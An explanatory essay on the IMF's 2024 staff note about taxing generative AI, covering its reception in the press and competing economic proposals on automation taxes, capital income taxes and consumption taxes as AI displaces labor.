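# The IMF's 2024 note on taxing generative AI: its reception and the rival proposals

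## What the IMF note recommended and how it was received

In June 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and advises them on economic policy, published *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how governments should tax and spend as generative AI spreads. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code on request. Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, through income tax and social security contributions, so a technology that replaces workers could shrink that revenue just as more people need public support. Some academics had proposed a tax on AI or robots in response. Brollo and colleagues advised against one and recommended that governments instead tax income from capital more heavily, whatever industry it comes from.

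The paper belongs to a series of staff discussion notes, in which IMF economists publish their own analysis to start a debate. The views of its seven authors are not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. Era Dabla-Norris and Ruud de Mooij led the work. Both were deputy directors of the Fiscal Affairs Department, which advises on taxes and budgets, as China Daily reported. De Mooij had earlier studied how self-employed people declare wages as profits to pay less tax, and the note draws on that research. IMF leadership was nonetheless involved, as Gita Gopinath, then first deputy managing director, gave the authors feedback and discussed the findings in public with a Washington Post columnist. A photograph of that talk accompanies IPS's *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of Artificial Intelligence to Humanity* (2024), a reprint of the blog post in which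 Dabla-Norris and de Mooij summarized the note.

A special AI tax falls only on AI systems, their use or investment in them, whereas a general tax on profits or capital falls on all industries. An automation tax makes it more expensive for firms to replace workers with machines or software; a robot tax is one kind. Capital income is the profits, dividends, interest and capital gains from owning assets. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The normal return is the minimum return that makes an investment worthwhile, and economic rent is any profit above it, for example from market power or a scarce asset.

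### The tax argument

The note starts from production efficiency, the principle that taxes should not change how firms choose to produce. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that the principle can hold even where governments must rely on taxes that distort other choices, such as how much people work. The rough reasoning is that if a tax makes software more expensive relative to staff, a firm that could do a job more cheaply with software keeps staff on it, and the economy gets less output from the same resources. A government that wants to help people who lose out does better to let output grow and then tax the resulting incomes. For capital, this means that every kind of investment should face the same tax burden, which rules out a special tax on AI or robots.

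The note gives reasons to depart from the principle. A firm that automates does not bear the full cost of a long spell of unemployment, so Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, among others, have built models in which an automation tax is worthwhile. Such a tax could also support the wages of workers who compete with machines. Brollo and colleagues doubt that the wage argument for taxing robots applies to generative AI. Robots mostly affect middle-skilled workers in routine jobs, so taxing robots narrows the wage gap between middle- and high-skilled workers but widens the gap between middle- and low-skilled workers. The effects of generative AI may vary even more across skill levels.

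In the body of the IMF note, the recommendation against a specific tax on generative AI rests more on the difficulty of running the tax than on production efficiency. A government would have to identify the technologies that displace labor and write them into law. Tax codes sort assets by useful life and similar traits, but a program's useful life doesn't show whether it replaces an accountant or helps her. Firms could also avoid the tax by relabeling assets or by producing or holding the AI abroad. The note makes its recommendation directly after these objections. Its executive summary adds that such taxes can hamper productivity growth.

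The note is more supportive of changing existing taxes. It assesses them using the marginal effective tax rate, which measures how much taxation raises the pre-tax return that an investment needs to break even. Suppose investors want 5 percent after tax and a project must earn 6.25 percent before tax to deliver it. Tax takes 1.25 points of the 6.25, so the rate is 20 percent. If the rate is the same for all assets, the tax system may discourage investment overall but does not favor one asset over another.

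Brollo and colleagues compared the tax rate on software, computer hardware and intellectual property with the rate on buildings. They singled out software because earlier research had found that it generally replaces labor: when software becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms raise their ratio of software to labor by about 1.7 percent. Machinery, by contrast, tends to complement workers. Almost every country in the comparison taxes acquired patents and trademarks more lightly than buildings, but most tax software and hardware more heavily. Exceptions include Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong. Brollo and colleagues advised such places to reconsider tax breaks that speed up the displacement of workers. They warned places that tax these assets heavily, many of them developing economies, that doing so may delay AI and the growth it brings.

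This advice also faces the problem of definition. As the note acknowledges, "software" covers both programs that replace staff and programs that make staff more productive. A government can at least withdraw a tax break using categories already in its tax code. But the note also observes that a higher rate on labor-displacing assets works like an automation tax, and that most countries already have one in this sense. Its objection therefore applies to a new tax with AI as its legal base, and much less to taxes that make automation more expensive through broad asset classes.

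The note's positive recommendation is to tax capital income more heavily, partly to address inequality and partly to raise revenue. In the European countries examined, the top tenth of earners of capital income received between 60 and 95 percent of it, while the top tenth of earners of labor income received 20 to 30 percent. In advanced economies, capital and labor bore similar average tax rates in the early 1980s, but by 2018 the rate on labor was almost 10 percentage points higher. A wider gap gives the self-employed more incentive to declare their earnings as profit, a subject of de Mooij's earlier research. A fall in labor's share of income would increase the resulting revenue loss.

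The IMF note also estimates that tax changes themselves lowered the labor share in advanced economies by 0.58 percentage points between 2005 and 2018, mainly through cuts in corporate tax rates. The evidence for this is weaker than the note's summary suggests. Corporate tax had no statistically significant effect across all 42 countries in the sample. The effect was significant only for advanced economies, and only at the lenient 90 percent level.

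The IMF note's list of measures begins with the corporate income tax, which the global minimum tax should protect from competition between countries. More than 140 countries have agreed to that minimum, an effective rate of 15 percent on multinational companies. The note also proposes a supplemental tax on excess profits, which would capture economic rent in any industry, not only AI. Finally, it recommends stronger taxes on capital gains, which owners can often defer by not selling, and better exchange of information between tax authorities.

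Mobility is a problem here too. Kasy (2025), in *Taxation and AI*, points out that multinationals traditionally owe tax where production occurs, and asks where the production of AI occurs. A company can move its profits to wherever the tax rate is lowest by setting fictitious prices for data and algorithms. Brollo and colleagues recognize this risk and call for a common approach between countries. Such coordination is a fair answer, but it would work equally well for a special AI tax.

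The note also favors taxing the carbon emissions of AI servers, so that the price of the technology reflects the environmental damage. A footnote adds that where no carbon tax exists, a tax on AI or on the energy it uses would be a crude and less efficient substitute. This is an exception to the note's advice against special taxes on AI.

On social protection, the note recommends broader and more generous unemployment insurance, retraining, and social assistance for the long-term unemployed. It found that industrial robots had pushed wages down about two-thirds less in US states with more generous unemployment benefits than in other states.

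### An automation tax in the authors' own simulation

The note also tests an automation tax, and the result is less negative than the note's advice about such a tax. The result depends on transition cost, the loss while displaced workers look for work, retrain or change sector.

The IMF note models an advanced economy with two sectors. Firms in both use labor, ordinary capital and automated capital, which can replace labor. Households consist of firm owners, employed workers and unemployed workers, whose only income is benefits. In one sector, automated capital becomes four times as productive by 2030, and labor then falls by 20 percent over about 15 years. These figures are meant to fit a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that automation could take over 20 to 30 percent of working time by 2030. The note acknowledges that the fit is loose, because McKinsey counted hours saved within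 jobs as well as whole jobs, and the model includes only whole jobs.

In the model, wages end up about 15 percent higher in the long run, and unemployment ends up lower than it began because the other sector hires. During the transition, however, unemployment rises and the consumption of people without work drops. A shock about half as large produces the same pattern with a milder transition.

Brollo and colleagues compared two temporary taxes that could fund unemployment benefits during the transition, one on labor income and one on automated capital, at several levels of transition cost. The automation tax makes automated capital more expensive, so firms replace fewer workers and unemployment rises less, but it also lowers productivity and, for a time, wages. It leaves people worse off than the labor tax if transition costs are modest, but better off if they are large, because it makes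 firms take account of costs they would otherwise ignore. The benefit when costs are large holds even if the government puts no value on redistribution. Brollo and colleagues conclude that the case for taxing generative AI becomes stronger if it disrupts work faster and more deeply than past automation did.

On the next page, the note recommends against taxing AI. This is only just compatible with the simulation's result. The model assumes that the government can tax automated capital directly, and the practical objections are all about whether a real government could. The simulation also makes the automation tax look better by comparing it with a tax on labor, which, in the note's view, governments already rely on too much. It does not compare the automation tax with higher taxes on capital income or excess profits. By the note's own account of the model by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo,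 a government free to adjust general taxes on capital and labor would not need an automation tax. The simulation therefore supports only the claim that a temporary automation tax can be better than a tax on wages when disruption is severe and better taxes are unavailable.

The condition does not appear in the executive summary, the concluding advice, or the IMF's blog post, *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024). In the post, Dabla-Norris and de Mooij write that "a tax on AI is not advisable" and add that a chatbot could not pay such a tax, since only people can.

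That line has a precedent. In 1984 a Volkswagen plant in Pennsylvania announced that it would replace hundreds of workers with robots, and a member of the public proposed that the robots pay federal income tax. The Treasury replied that inanimate objects do not file returns. Eyal (2026) retells the story in *SSRN Review Roundup*, drawing on the legal scholar Harpaz's article "Taxing AI". The argument is weak. Robot tax proposals collect revenue from corporate owners, as Avi-Yonah (2025) notes in *Taxation of Autonomous AI*. And if the objection to a robot tax is that people ultimately bear it, the same objection applies to the corporate income tax, which Dabla-Norris and de Mooij want to strengthen.

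The condition reappeared half a year later in *AI and Role of Fiscal Policies*, a talk Dabla-Norris (2025) gave to the IMF's evaluation office. She said that taxing automation raises welfare when the costs of adjustment for labor are high, and that AI taxes are difficult to implement in practice. This is the more accurate summary of what she and her colleagues had found.

The IMF note urges governments to prepare for highly disruptive scenarios, but a government that waits for mass displacement of workers before designing an automation tax will have the tax too late. Xavier Oberson, a Swiss tax scholar and one of the first academics to propose a robot tax, makes this case in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. He wants work to begin now because an AI tax could take as long to negotiate as the global minimum tax, which took years. If plenty of people still have jobs when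 the tax is ready, governments need not use it. Preparing a tax in this way fits the simulation better than flatly refusing one, but it doesn't bring anyone closer to a workable definition of taxable AI.

### Press coverage in June 2024

Most general news outlets led with jobs. Dabla-Norris told the Financial Times that the shift to AI could be painful for workers, and the quotation also appears in The News International's *IMF raises concerns about rising inequality caused by AI*, which opens with labor disruption and inequality and mentions the advice against special AI taxes only later. RTÉ's *IMF calls for stronger social safety net to 'broaden' gains from AI* and TRT World's *Fiscal policy key to sharing generative-AI gains, reducing inequality* (2024) have nearly identical openings, which warn of white-collar job losses. One headline in this group did mention taxes, that of AméricaEconomía's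 *IMF warns about the impact of generative AI on employment* (2024), which goes on to mention the call for stronger capital taxes.

Other coverage singled out particular taxes. The Irish Examiner's *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF* led with the excess profits tax and the carbon charge. TechRadar's headline, *IMF suggests taxing CO2 emissions caused by AI*, mentioned only the carbon charge, which takes up just a few lines of the note. TechSpot misstated the reasons for the carbon tax, presenting it as a way to replace tax revenue lost as jobs disappear and to counter the dominance of a few giant firms. Brollo and colleagues support the tax because emissions harm the environment.

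Fitzgerald (2024) made a plainer error in *Countries need to take 'agile approach' in age of AI, IMF says*, an article for the Emirati newspaper The National. He wrote that the note had suggested a "global minimum wealth tax", but it contains no such proposal. The note discusses the global minimum corporate tax, which sets a floor under what multinationals pay on each year's profits. A wealth tax takes a share of what people own, whether or not it earned anything that year, and on that subject the note only refers readers to another IMF paper. The rest of Fitzgerald's article is useful because he quotes the press briefing. Dabla-Norris argued there that countries have room to strengthen existing taxes before adding new ones, and de Mooij described the measures on capital income as "options that countries can explore", which is much milder than most of the headlines.

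For *A 43-page IMF report on AI warns of 'profound concerns'* (2024), Business Insider staff uploaded the note to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed its summary. The summary accurately reports some of the tax advice: no special AI tax, a review of incentives that favor displacement, and stronger taxes on capital income. It omits the automation-tax simulation, the excess profits tax and the carbon tax. The tax advice in the note's executive summary omits all three too, so a hurried human reader would probably have produced much the same list. Neither Fitzgerald nor the reports in The News International and TechSpot mention that the note includes a case in which taxing automation helps. This is hardly the reporters' fault, since the finding is on page 19 and absent from the blog post.

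### Replies from economists and later IMF statements

Few economists have criticized the note directly. Outside commentary mostly concerns its premises, such as Kasy's question about the location of AI production. Avi-Yonah argues that robot taxes are inadequate for autonomous AI that is not fully under the control of its owners, programmers or users. The note also rejects such taxes, but for different reasons. In Project Syndicate's *Will AI Mean Higher Taxes?*, the economist Dambisa Moyo comes close to the note's own recommendations, writing that job losses may force governments to raise taxes on wealth and corporate profits.

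The closest support for the note comes from within the IMF. Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, argue that taxes aimed specifically at AI are inefficient and that people ultimately bear the burden. They want governments to capture the rents of the digital era, address cross-border problems and protect equity without stifling innovation. This repeats the 2024 note's position, and the paper's title repeats the note's joke. The support is not independent, since Hebous is a deputy division chief in the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, according to his staff biography, *Shafik Hebous*, and Brollo and colleagues had relied on his earlier work for the note's passages on excess profits and the minimum tax.

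IMF economists returned to the subject in April 2026 with *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues 2026), which cites the note and changes its emphasis. It reports on a December 2025 workshop that the IMF held with the economist Anton Korinek's research initiative at the University of Virginia. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts worked through two scenarios in which AI can do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. Firms adopt it slowly and unevenly in one scenario, and quickly and almost everywhere in the other. Dabla-Norris also guided this work, which carries the same disclaimer as the note.

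The paper gives a less optimistic view of corporate tax than the 2024 note. It argues that higher corporate rates may replace only part of the revenue lost from taxes on wages, because capital is mobile and countries compete for it. The shortfall would be worst under rapid AI adoption and in countries that import AI services and produce few themselves. The paper therefore puts more weight on taxing economic rents and individuals' capital income, with safeguards against avoidance.

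Barhoumi and colleagues also advise governments to avoid "blunt 'robot taxes'" in all scenarios, including rapid displacement, where the 2024 simulation had supported a temporary automation tax. They offer no new simulation to compare with the old one, and the word "blunt" leaves open the possibility of a narrower tax, which they do not describe.

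## The argument that the US tax code favors automation

One of the models that the IMF note cites in favor of an automation tax comes from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), economists then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston University. They argue that the United States taxes labor heavily and machines lightly, so firms automate work that people could do almost as cheaply.

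Their effective tax rate on labor compares what a job costs the employer with what it is worth to the worker. It combines the 15.3 percent payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10 percent, and counts a dollar of benefits as worth about 65 cents to workers. The rate has stayed around 25.5 percent. Including the public benefits that people lose when they take a job raises it to 33.5 percent.

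The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall up to the 2010s came from more generous depreciation rules. A firm normally deducts the price of a machine from its taxable profit over several years. Bonus depreciation lets it deduct part of the price immediately, which is worth more because the tax saving comes sooner. Congress introduced a 30 percent bonus in 2002 and raised it in steps, and the 2017 law set it at 100 percent, known as full expensing. A company that borrows to invest also deducts the interest. Together, full expensing and the interest deduction amount to a subsidy if the company's lenders pay a lower tax rate than it does.

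### Why a tax difference leads to too much automation

In the model, output comes from a range of tasks, ranked by how good people are at them relative to machines. Machines do the tasks below a dividing line, and people do those above it. At the line, a task costs a firm the same whether a person or a machine does it. Automating a task near the line therefore saves the firm almost nothing but still displaces workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

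The displacement would matter little if workers could move at once to equally good jobs. But firms often pay more than the lowest wage workers would accept, because of bargaining or to motivate staff, and they hire too few people as a result. Taxes on labor add to this gap between actual and acceptable wages, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at 15 percent, the middle of the range of estimates of how much workers permanently lose after a layoff.

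Suppose a claims clerk costs her employer $52,000 a year, and a software system priced at $200,000 could do her work. The system loses $40,000 of its value each year, and investors want a 5 percent return after tax, or $10,000. At an effective tax rate of 5 percent, it must earn $10,526 to leave them that much. The system therefore costs $50,526 a year, so the firm replaces the clerk. If capital were taxed at the same 25.5 percent rate as labor, the system would cost $53,423 and she would keep her job. Automating saves the firm $1,474 a year but costs the government more than $10,000 a year in tax revenue until she finds other work.

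The tax difference changes the cost of the system by only about $2,900, because the tax applies to the investors' return, not the whole price. It can therefore change the decision only when the system and the clerk cost nearly the same. If AI could do the clerk's work for $5,000, no plausible tax on capital would save her job.

The best tax rates depend on elasticities, which measure how many percent more capital or labor people supply when they keep 1 percent more of the return. The optimal rates on capital (τ<sub>k</sub>) and labor (τ<sub>l</sub>) satisfy:

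τ<sub>k</sub> / (1 − τ<sub>k</sub>) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × 1/ε<sub>k</sub>

τ<sub>l</sub> / (1 − τ<sub>l</sub>) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × 1/ε<sub>l</sub> − ρ / (1 + μ)

Here ε<sub>k</sub> and ε<sub>l</sub> are the two elasticities, μ is the social value of additional public revenue, and ρ is the labor-market gap of 0.15. Acemoglu and colleagues use elasticities of 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor, which imply a μ of about 0.31. The formulas then give optimal tax rates of 26.65 percent on capital and 18.22 percent on labor. Without the labor-market gap, the labor rate would be about 25 percent, so the gap accounts for most of the difference between the two rates.

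### What the reforms would achieve

The estimates below start from the tax system of the 2010s, before the 2017 reform.

| Reform | Tax on capital | Tax on labor | Automation tax | Change in employment | Change in labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25.5% | None | – | – |
| Optimal general taxes | 26.65% | 18.22% | None | +4.02% | +0.78 points |
| Automation tax alone | 10% | 25.5% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points |
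| Automation tax, lower capital tax | 8.39% | 25.5% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +2.44 points |
| Automation tax, lower labor tax | 10% | 24.89% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +2.54 points |

Under an automation tax of 10.15 percent, a firm automates a task only if doing so cuts the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent. The tax is narrower than a tax on all robots because it applies only to tasks near the dividing line between work done by people and work done by machines.

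Once general taxes have corrected the cost of labor and capital, production efficiency applies and the best policy includes no automation tax. If politics or the fear of capital flight keeps general taxes from their best levels, employment stays too low, and blocking so-so automation saves jobs with little loss of output. In the model, the automation tax alone reduces net output by 0.10 percent.

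One of these limited reforms combines an automation tax with a cut in the tax on capital, even though the tax on capital is already too low. The cut makes machines cheaper in tasks that firms have already automated, which raises output and increases demand for the people who do the remaining tasks. The automation tax stops firms from using the cheaper capital to displace more workers.

Both this argument and the IMF note support higher general taxes on capital, and neither supports an automation tax once those taxes are high enough. They therefore differ only over what to do if the taxes cannot be raised that far. Even then, Acemoglu emphasized removing tax breaks. In Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary of the conference draft, he praised reform for ending the "artificial incentives, created by bonus depreciation" while leaving automation decisions to firms.

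The IMF note and Acemoglu and colleagues differ, however, on which capital taxes matter. The note favors an excess profits tax, which would not change the clerk's case because the software that replaces her earns little more than the normal return. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a higher corporate tax and slower depreciation, which raise the cost of using machines.

### Objections and replies

The estimated gains are sensitive to the assumptions. The estimated employment gain from removing the bias was 6.5 percent in the conference draft and 4.02 percent in the published version. The welfare gain is much smaller, equivalent to a 0.38 percent rise in consumption.

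The result depends most on the elasticity of capital. Eric Zwick, one of the paper's two published discussants, pointed to earlier estimates between 6 and 14, roughly ten or more times the paper's figure of 0.65. By the paper's test for bias, with its other values unchanged, the bias against labor disappears at an elasticity of about 2.8 under the tax rates of the 2010s, and at about 6 under the rates after 2017. The other discussant, Lawrence Katz, worried that international mobility could push the elasticity above 1, which would shrink the bias without removing it. Acemoglu replied that capital may be very elastic for a single firm but that the total supply from savers is less so, and he acknowledged that the evidence is noisy. The direction of the bias is therefore the same under a fairly wide range of assumptions, but Zwick's higher figures would reverse it.

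Zwick also objected that the model has frictions in the labor market but none in the capital market. When Acemoglu and colleagues added an equal friction for capital, the gains in employment and welfare fell by about half.

Economists also dispute whether bonus depreciation replaces workers. Zwick noted that it changes only the timing of deductions, so it is worth little when interest rates are low. In the studies he cited, firms that bought more equipment because of bonus depreciation also paid more in wages, and local employment held steady or rose. One study found that such firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Olivier Blanchard, a former IMF chief economist, was disappointed that the paper had so little direct evidence of how taxes affect automation.

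The employment findings are compatible with the model, which also predicts that capital tax cuts create jobs, but at a higher cost per job than labor tax cuts. The capital tax cuts between 2000 and the 2010s raised employment by an estimated 1.01 percent, at a cost of $162,851 in revenue per job. A cut in labor taxes with the same total cost would have raised employment by 3.56 percent, at $45,954 per job.

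The same comparison weakens part of the reply from the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors lighter taxes on investment. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Garrett Watson reports the foundation's estimate that permanent bonus depreciation and immediate deductions for research would create 230,000 full-time jobs. The estimate doesn't show whether cutting payroll taxes by the same amount would create more.

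Watson has a better point about productivity. A study of 17 countries found that robots raised growth and wages without reducing total hours worked, although it found some harm to low-skilled workers. If automation usually raises productivity a lot, fewer of the affected tasks are "so-so", meaning that automating them barely raises productivity. But the study covers robots from 1993 to 2007, and the average gain could be large even if the gains on the last tasks automated were tiny.

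He also argues that full expensing treats capital and labor alike, since firms already deduct wages immediately. This is true of the tax on profits, but payroll tax still makes the worker more expensive. His evidence that labor and capital face similar tax rates concerns average rates, but the decision to automate a borderline task depends on the tax rate on a break-even investment, which, as he explains, full expensing can cut to zero.

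The practical objections are harder to answer. Katz raised the problem of definition that the IMF note later raised. He added that self-driving trucks might look like so-so automation but still open new markets by making transport cheaper. He cited French evidence that automation increases employment in industries that face foreign competition, where firms that don't automate might lose business. He thought wage subsidies for workers at risk would be more workable.

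The relabeling that the IMF note warned of already happens with bonus depreciation. Zwick pointed to an industry of consultants who reclassify parts of buildings as assets that qualify for it. Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of an automation tax needed more thought, and instead supported reducing the subsidy to capital and cutting payroll taxes. South Korea has cut back one such subsidy, a tax credit for investment in automation. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, cite research suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

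### What Congress did in 2025

Under the 2017 law, the share of an investment that firms could deduct immediately fell to 80 percent in 2023 and by another 20 points each year after that. The IMF note, written during this phase-out, projected that full expensing of software and equipment would expire by 2026.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, made permanent an immediate deduction for the full price of equipment and purchased software acquired after January 19 of that year. It also restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, including software development. Since 2022, firms had had to spread that deduction over five years. Firms must still write off most commercial buildings over 39 years, though the act made a temporary exception for new factories.

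The act thus restores the tax treatment behind the 5 percent estimate. The corporate tax rate remains 21 percent and the payroll tax 15.3 percent, as in 2018, so the gap between labor and capital is probably again about 20 percentage points. This figure applies an old calculation to the new law and is not a new estimate. Two arguments for a smaller gap have since weakened. The Congressional Budget Office had left bonus depreciation out of its 2014 estimates because lawmakers might not renew it. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which made early deductions more valuable than when Zwick wrote.

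Many firms pay for AI by subscription or by use and deduct the fee like any other running cost. They benefit from expensing only if the provider passes on its tax savings on chips and servers, but the payroll tax on a worker whom the AI might replace affects them directly.

### Other routes to an automation tax

Other economists have found reasons to tax automation that do not depend on a biased tax code. Costinot and Werning (2018) argue in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that if robots lower some people's wages more than others' and the income tax cannot fully offset this, a government that cares about equality may accept some loss of output to slow the spread of robots. The optimal tax is small, between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?*. It may even fall as automation deepens and inequality rises. The estimate uses evidence on US industrial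 robots from 1990 to 2007, so it is a poor guide to the right rate for generative AI.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a case for slowing automation that holds even if the government does not care about equality. Displaced workers earn less until they retrain or change occupation. They would like to borrow to get through those years but can't borrow enough. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. Slowing automation raises workers' incomes when they need the money most.

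The best tax in this model starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Like the tax in the IMF note's simulation, it is useful only during the transition. It lengthens the half-life of automation, the time the economy takes to get halfway through the change, from 16 to 22 years. Welfare rises by 0.80 percent for displaced workers and falls by 0.19 percent for other workers and 0.08 percent for new generations, for an overall gain of 0.20 percent. If the government could give displaced workers enough money that they didn't need to borrow, it would not need the tax. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that giving these workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker.

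Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, consider how one firm's layoffs affect other firms' sales. Suppose, using their illustrative values, that a worker earns $50,000 and AI can do her job for $15,000. After being laid off, she replaces 30 percent of her lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's goods. The firm saves $35,000, while the industry loses $17,500 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that laid her off bears only $1,750 of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate and so saves less, and firms keep automating tasks that raise their own profit but reduce the industry's total. In a market with very many firms, they automate twice as much as they would if they decided together. In the ten-firm example, a tax of $15,750 per displaced worker, equal to the loss imposed on rivals, would correct the excess automation.

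A tax on capital income would not help in this model. It takes the same share of profit however much a firm automates, so the most profitable level of automation stays the same. This appears to contradict both the IMF note and Acemoglu and colleagues, but it follows from the model's assumption that firms deduct the whole cost of AI, much as they do under full expensing. The tax therefore doesn't make AI more expensive relative to workers, as a capital tax on the return to the machine itself would.

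The model's result that workers and owners both lose also needs qualifying. In the basic version, the industry produces the same quantity however many people it lays off, so lost spending only lowers prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count wages and profits in money and leave out what buyers gain from those lower prices. The result also depends on displaced workers ending up with lower incomes. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, since laid-off workers have usually suffered lasting losses, but they acknowledged in March 2026 that displacement had not yet reached the scale needed to test their theory.

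## Korinek and Lockwood on taxation when AI replaces labor

Acemoglu and most other supporters of an automation tax assume that people will go on living mainly from wages, but Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia studies what happens if they can't. In the IMF note, Brollo and colleagues cite him among the economists who have studied AI's effects on jobs and productivity. They also take from his 2022 paper with Schindler and Stiglitz the warning that developing economies could lose tax revenue, because they specialize in labor-intensive industries that automation may bring back to rich countries. Their advice to prepare for both business as usual and severe disruption also resembles Korinek's scenario planning.

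In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026), Korinek and his Virginia colleague Lee Lockwood set out what governments should tax in an economy with little paid work. Dabla-Norris and Anh Nguyen, who co-wrote the IMF note, commented on the paper before publication. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it on January 8, 2026, with a shorter article, *The future of tax policy*. The article disclosed that Korinek held an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review it.

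Anthropic hired him two months later (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Anthropic, he joined its Economic Research team, on leave from Virginia, to lead work on how AI could reshape economic activity. The paper's advice against taxing AI hardware in the near term suits AI companies. But that advice follows from production efficiency, which is also the IMF note's starting point, and Korinek and Lockwood favor heavy taxes on any monopoly profits those companies earn.

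### The limit on taxes on wages

Korinek and Lockwood consider transformative AI, meaning machines that can do virtually all economically valuable work, and divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also consume most of the output. They acknowledge that people may keep paying for some things made by humans, so labor might not lose all its value.

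In their model, people differ in how productive they are at work and in how much wealth they start with. The government taxes wages, consumption and capital income at flat rates and pays the revenue out equally to everyone.

Let α be the share of national income that goes to capital, so that labor receives 1 − α. A wage tax at rate τ then raises τ(1 − α) of output. A higher rate also makes people work less. The elasticity ε measures by how many percent work falls when the share of pay that people keep falls by 1 percent, with the capital stock and the consumption tax unchanged. When work falls by 1 percent, output falls by only 1 − α percent, because labor is just one of the inputs. Revenue is therefore proportional to τ(1 − τ)<sup>ε(1 − α)</sup>, which is highest at τ = 1 / [1 + ε(1 − α)]. At that rate, revenue as a share of output is:

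(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

If ε = 0.5 and capital receives 40 percent of income, a wage tax can raise at most 0.6 / 1.3, or 46 percent of output. If capital receives 80 percent, the tax can raise at most 0.2 / 1.1, or 18 percent. All US taxes together raise about 25 percent of GDP, so no wage tax could replace them in the second case. With this value of ε, a wage tax can't raise enough to replace them once labor's share drops below about 29 percent.

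These limits correspond to tax rates of 77 and 91 percent, which no government would want to approach. At 77 percent, output would be about 36 percent lower than with no wage tax. If AI makes the economy much larger, however, wage tax revenue could rise in dollars even as it falls as a share of GDP.

### Why Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes

A consumption tax still raises revenue as wages shrink because people pay it when they spend, whether the money came from a job, a dividend or an inheritance. A 25 percent tax added to prices cuts what people can buy by 20 percent. It has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. The wealth tax makes it redistributive in the model, since the rich pay more and everyone receives the same payment back. If labor earned nothing, a very high consumption tax could bring everyone's consumption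 close to equal without discouraging saving.

A tax on the return to savings discourages saving. Suppose savings earn 5 percent a year and the government takes a fifth of that, leaving 4 percent. The tax reduces what the savings can buy by about 1 percent after one year, 9 percent after ten years and 25 percent after thirty. A consumption tax, by contrast, takes the same share whenever the saver spends. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want to leave the normal return untaxed. They prove that, in their model, a government could replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off.

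The proof needs strong assumptions, including that anyone can borrow freely and that differences in earning power never change. According to the appendix, people who cannot save would gain nothing from untaxed returns but would still pay the higher consumption tax.

In practice, consumption taxes also have limits, because people evade them or do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States would need a flat consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace all its current taxes. If a government cannot raise the rate high enough, they find it should also tax the normal return to capital. A small initial tax on capital income moves money from richer to poorer people and barely changes how much anyone saves.

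Economic rent is the return beyond what an investor needs to go ahead with a project. Suppose a company would build a data center for a return of 5 percent but earns 20 percent because it owns data that nobody else can copy. Taxing the extra 15 points leaves the project worth building, whereas taxing the first 5 may stop it. Governments can therefore tax rents at high rates, and Korinek and Lockwood expect rents to become a more valuable tax base as capital's share grows. Their examples include land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopoly profits.

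In practice it is hard to tell rent from a reward for risk. If one AI start-up in ten succeeds, its huge profit may be only what investors needed to back all ten. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a government that can't separate the two and must tax all capital income at one rate. If its ability to tax consumption is limited, the best rate on capital income is higher than it would be without rents.

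### Where they differ from the IMF note

Both papers predict that wages will become a weaker tax base, support taxing rents, and oppose taxing AI equipment for now. They disagree about ordinary interest, dividends and capital gains. The IMF note calls for heavier taxes on capital income in general, with the same marginal effective tax rate on every kind of investment, while Korinek and Lockwood think that rate should ideally be zero.

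This disagreement is about theory, particularly which taxes a government can really use. It does not come from a difference in time horizon. Although the note is about generative AI and Korinek and Lockwood look ahead to an economy without work, they list the exemption for the normal return among the lessons for today's economy. If a consumption tax and equal payments can do all the redistribution, a tax on the normal return only adds a cost. The note deals with existing tax systems, in which the self-employed can declare wages as profits, so a low rate on capital also reduces revenue from labor. Korinek and Lockwood's own result for limited consumption taxes supports the note where such taxes are limited, as they clearly are in the United States, which relies little on them at the federal level.

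They also acknowledge that other specialists, including Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, recommend taxing capital income without exempting the normal return. The two papers are closer over a longer horizon, because Korinek and Lockwood make capital the main tax base in their second stage.

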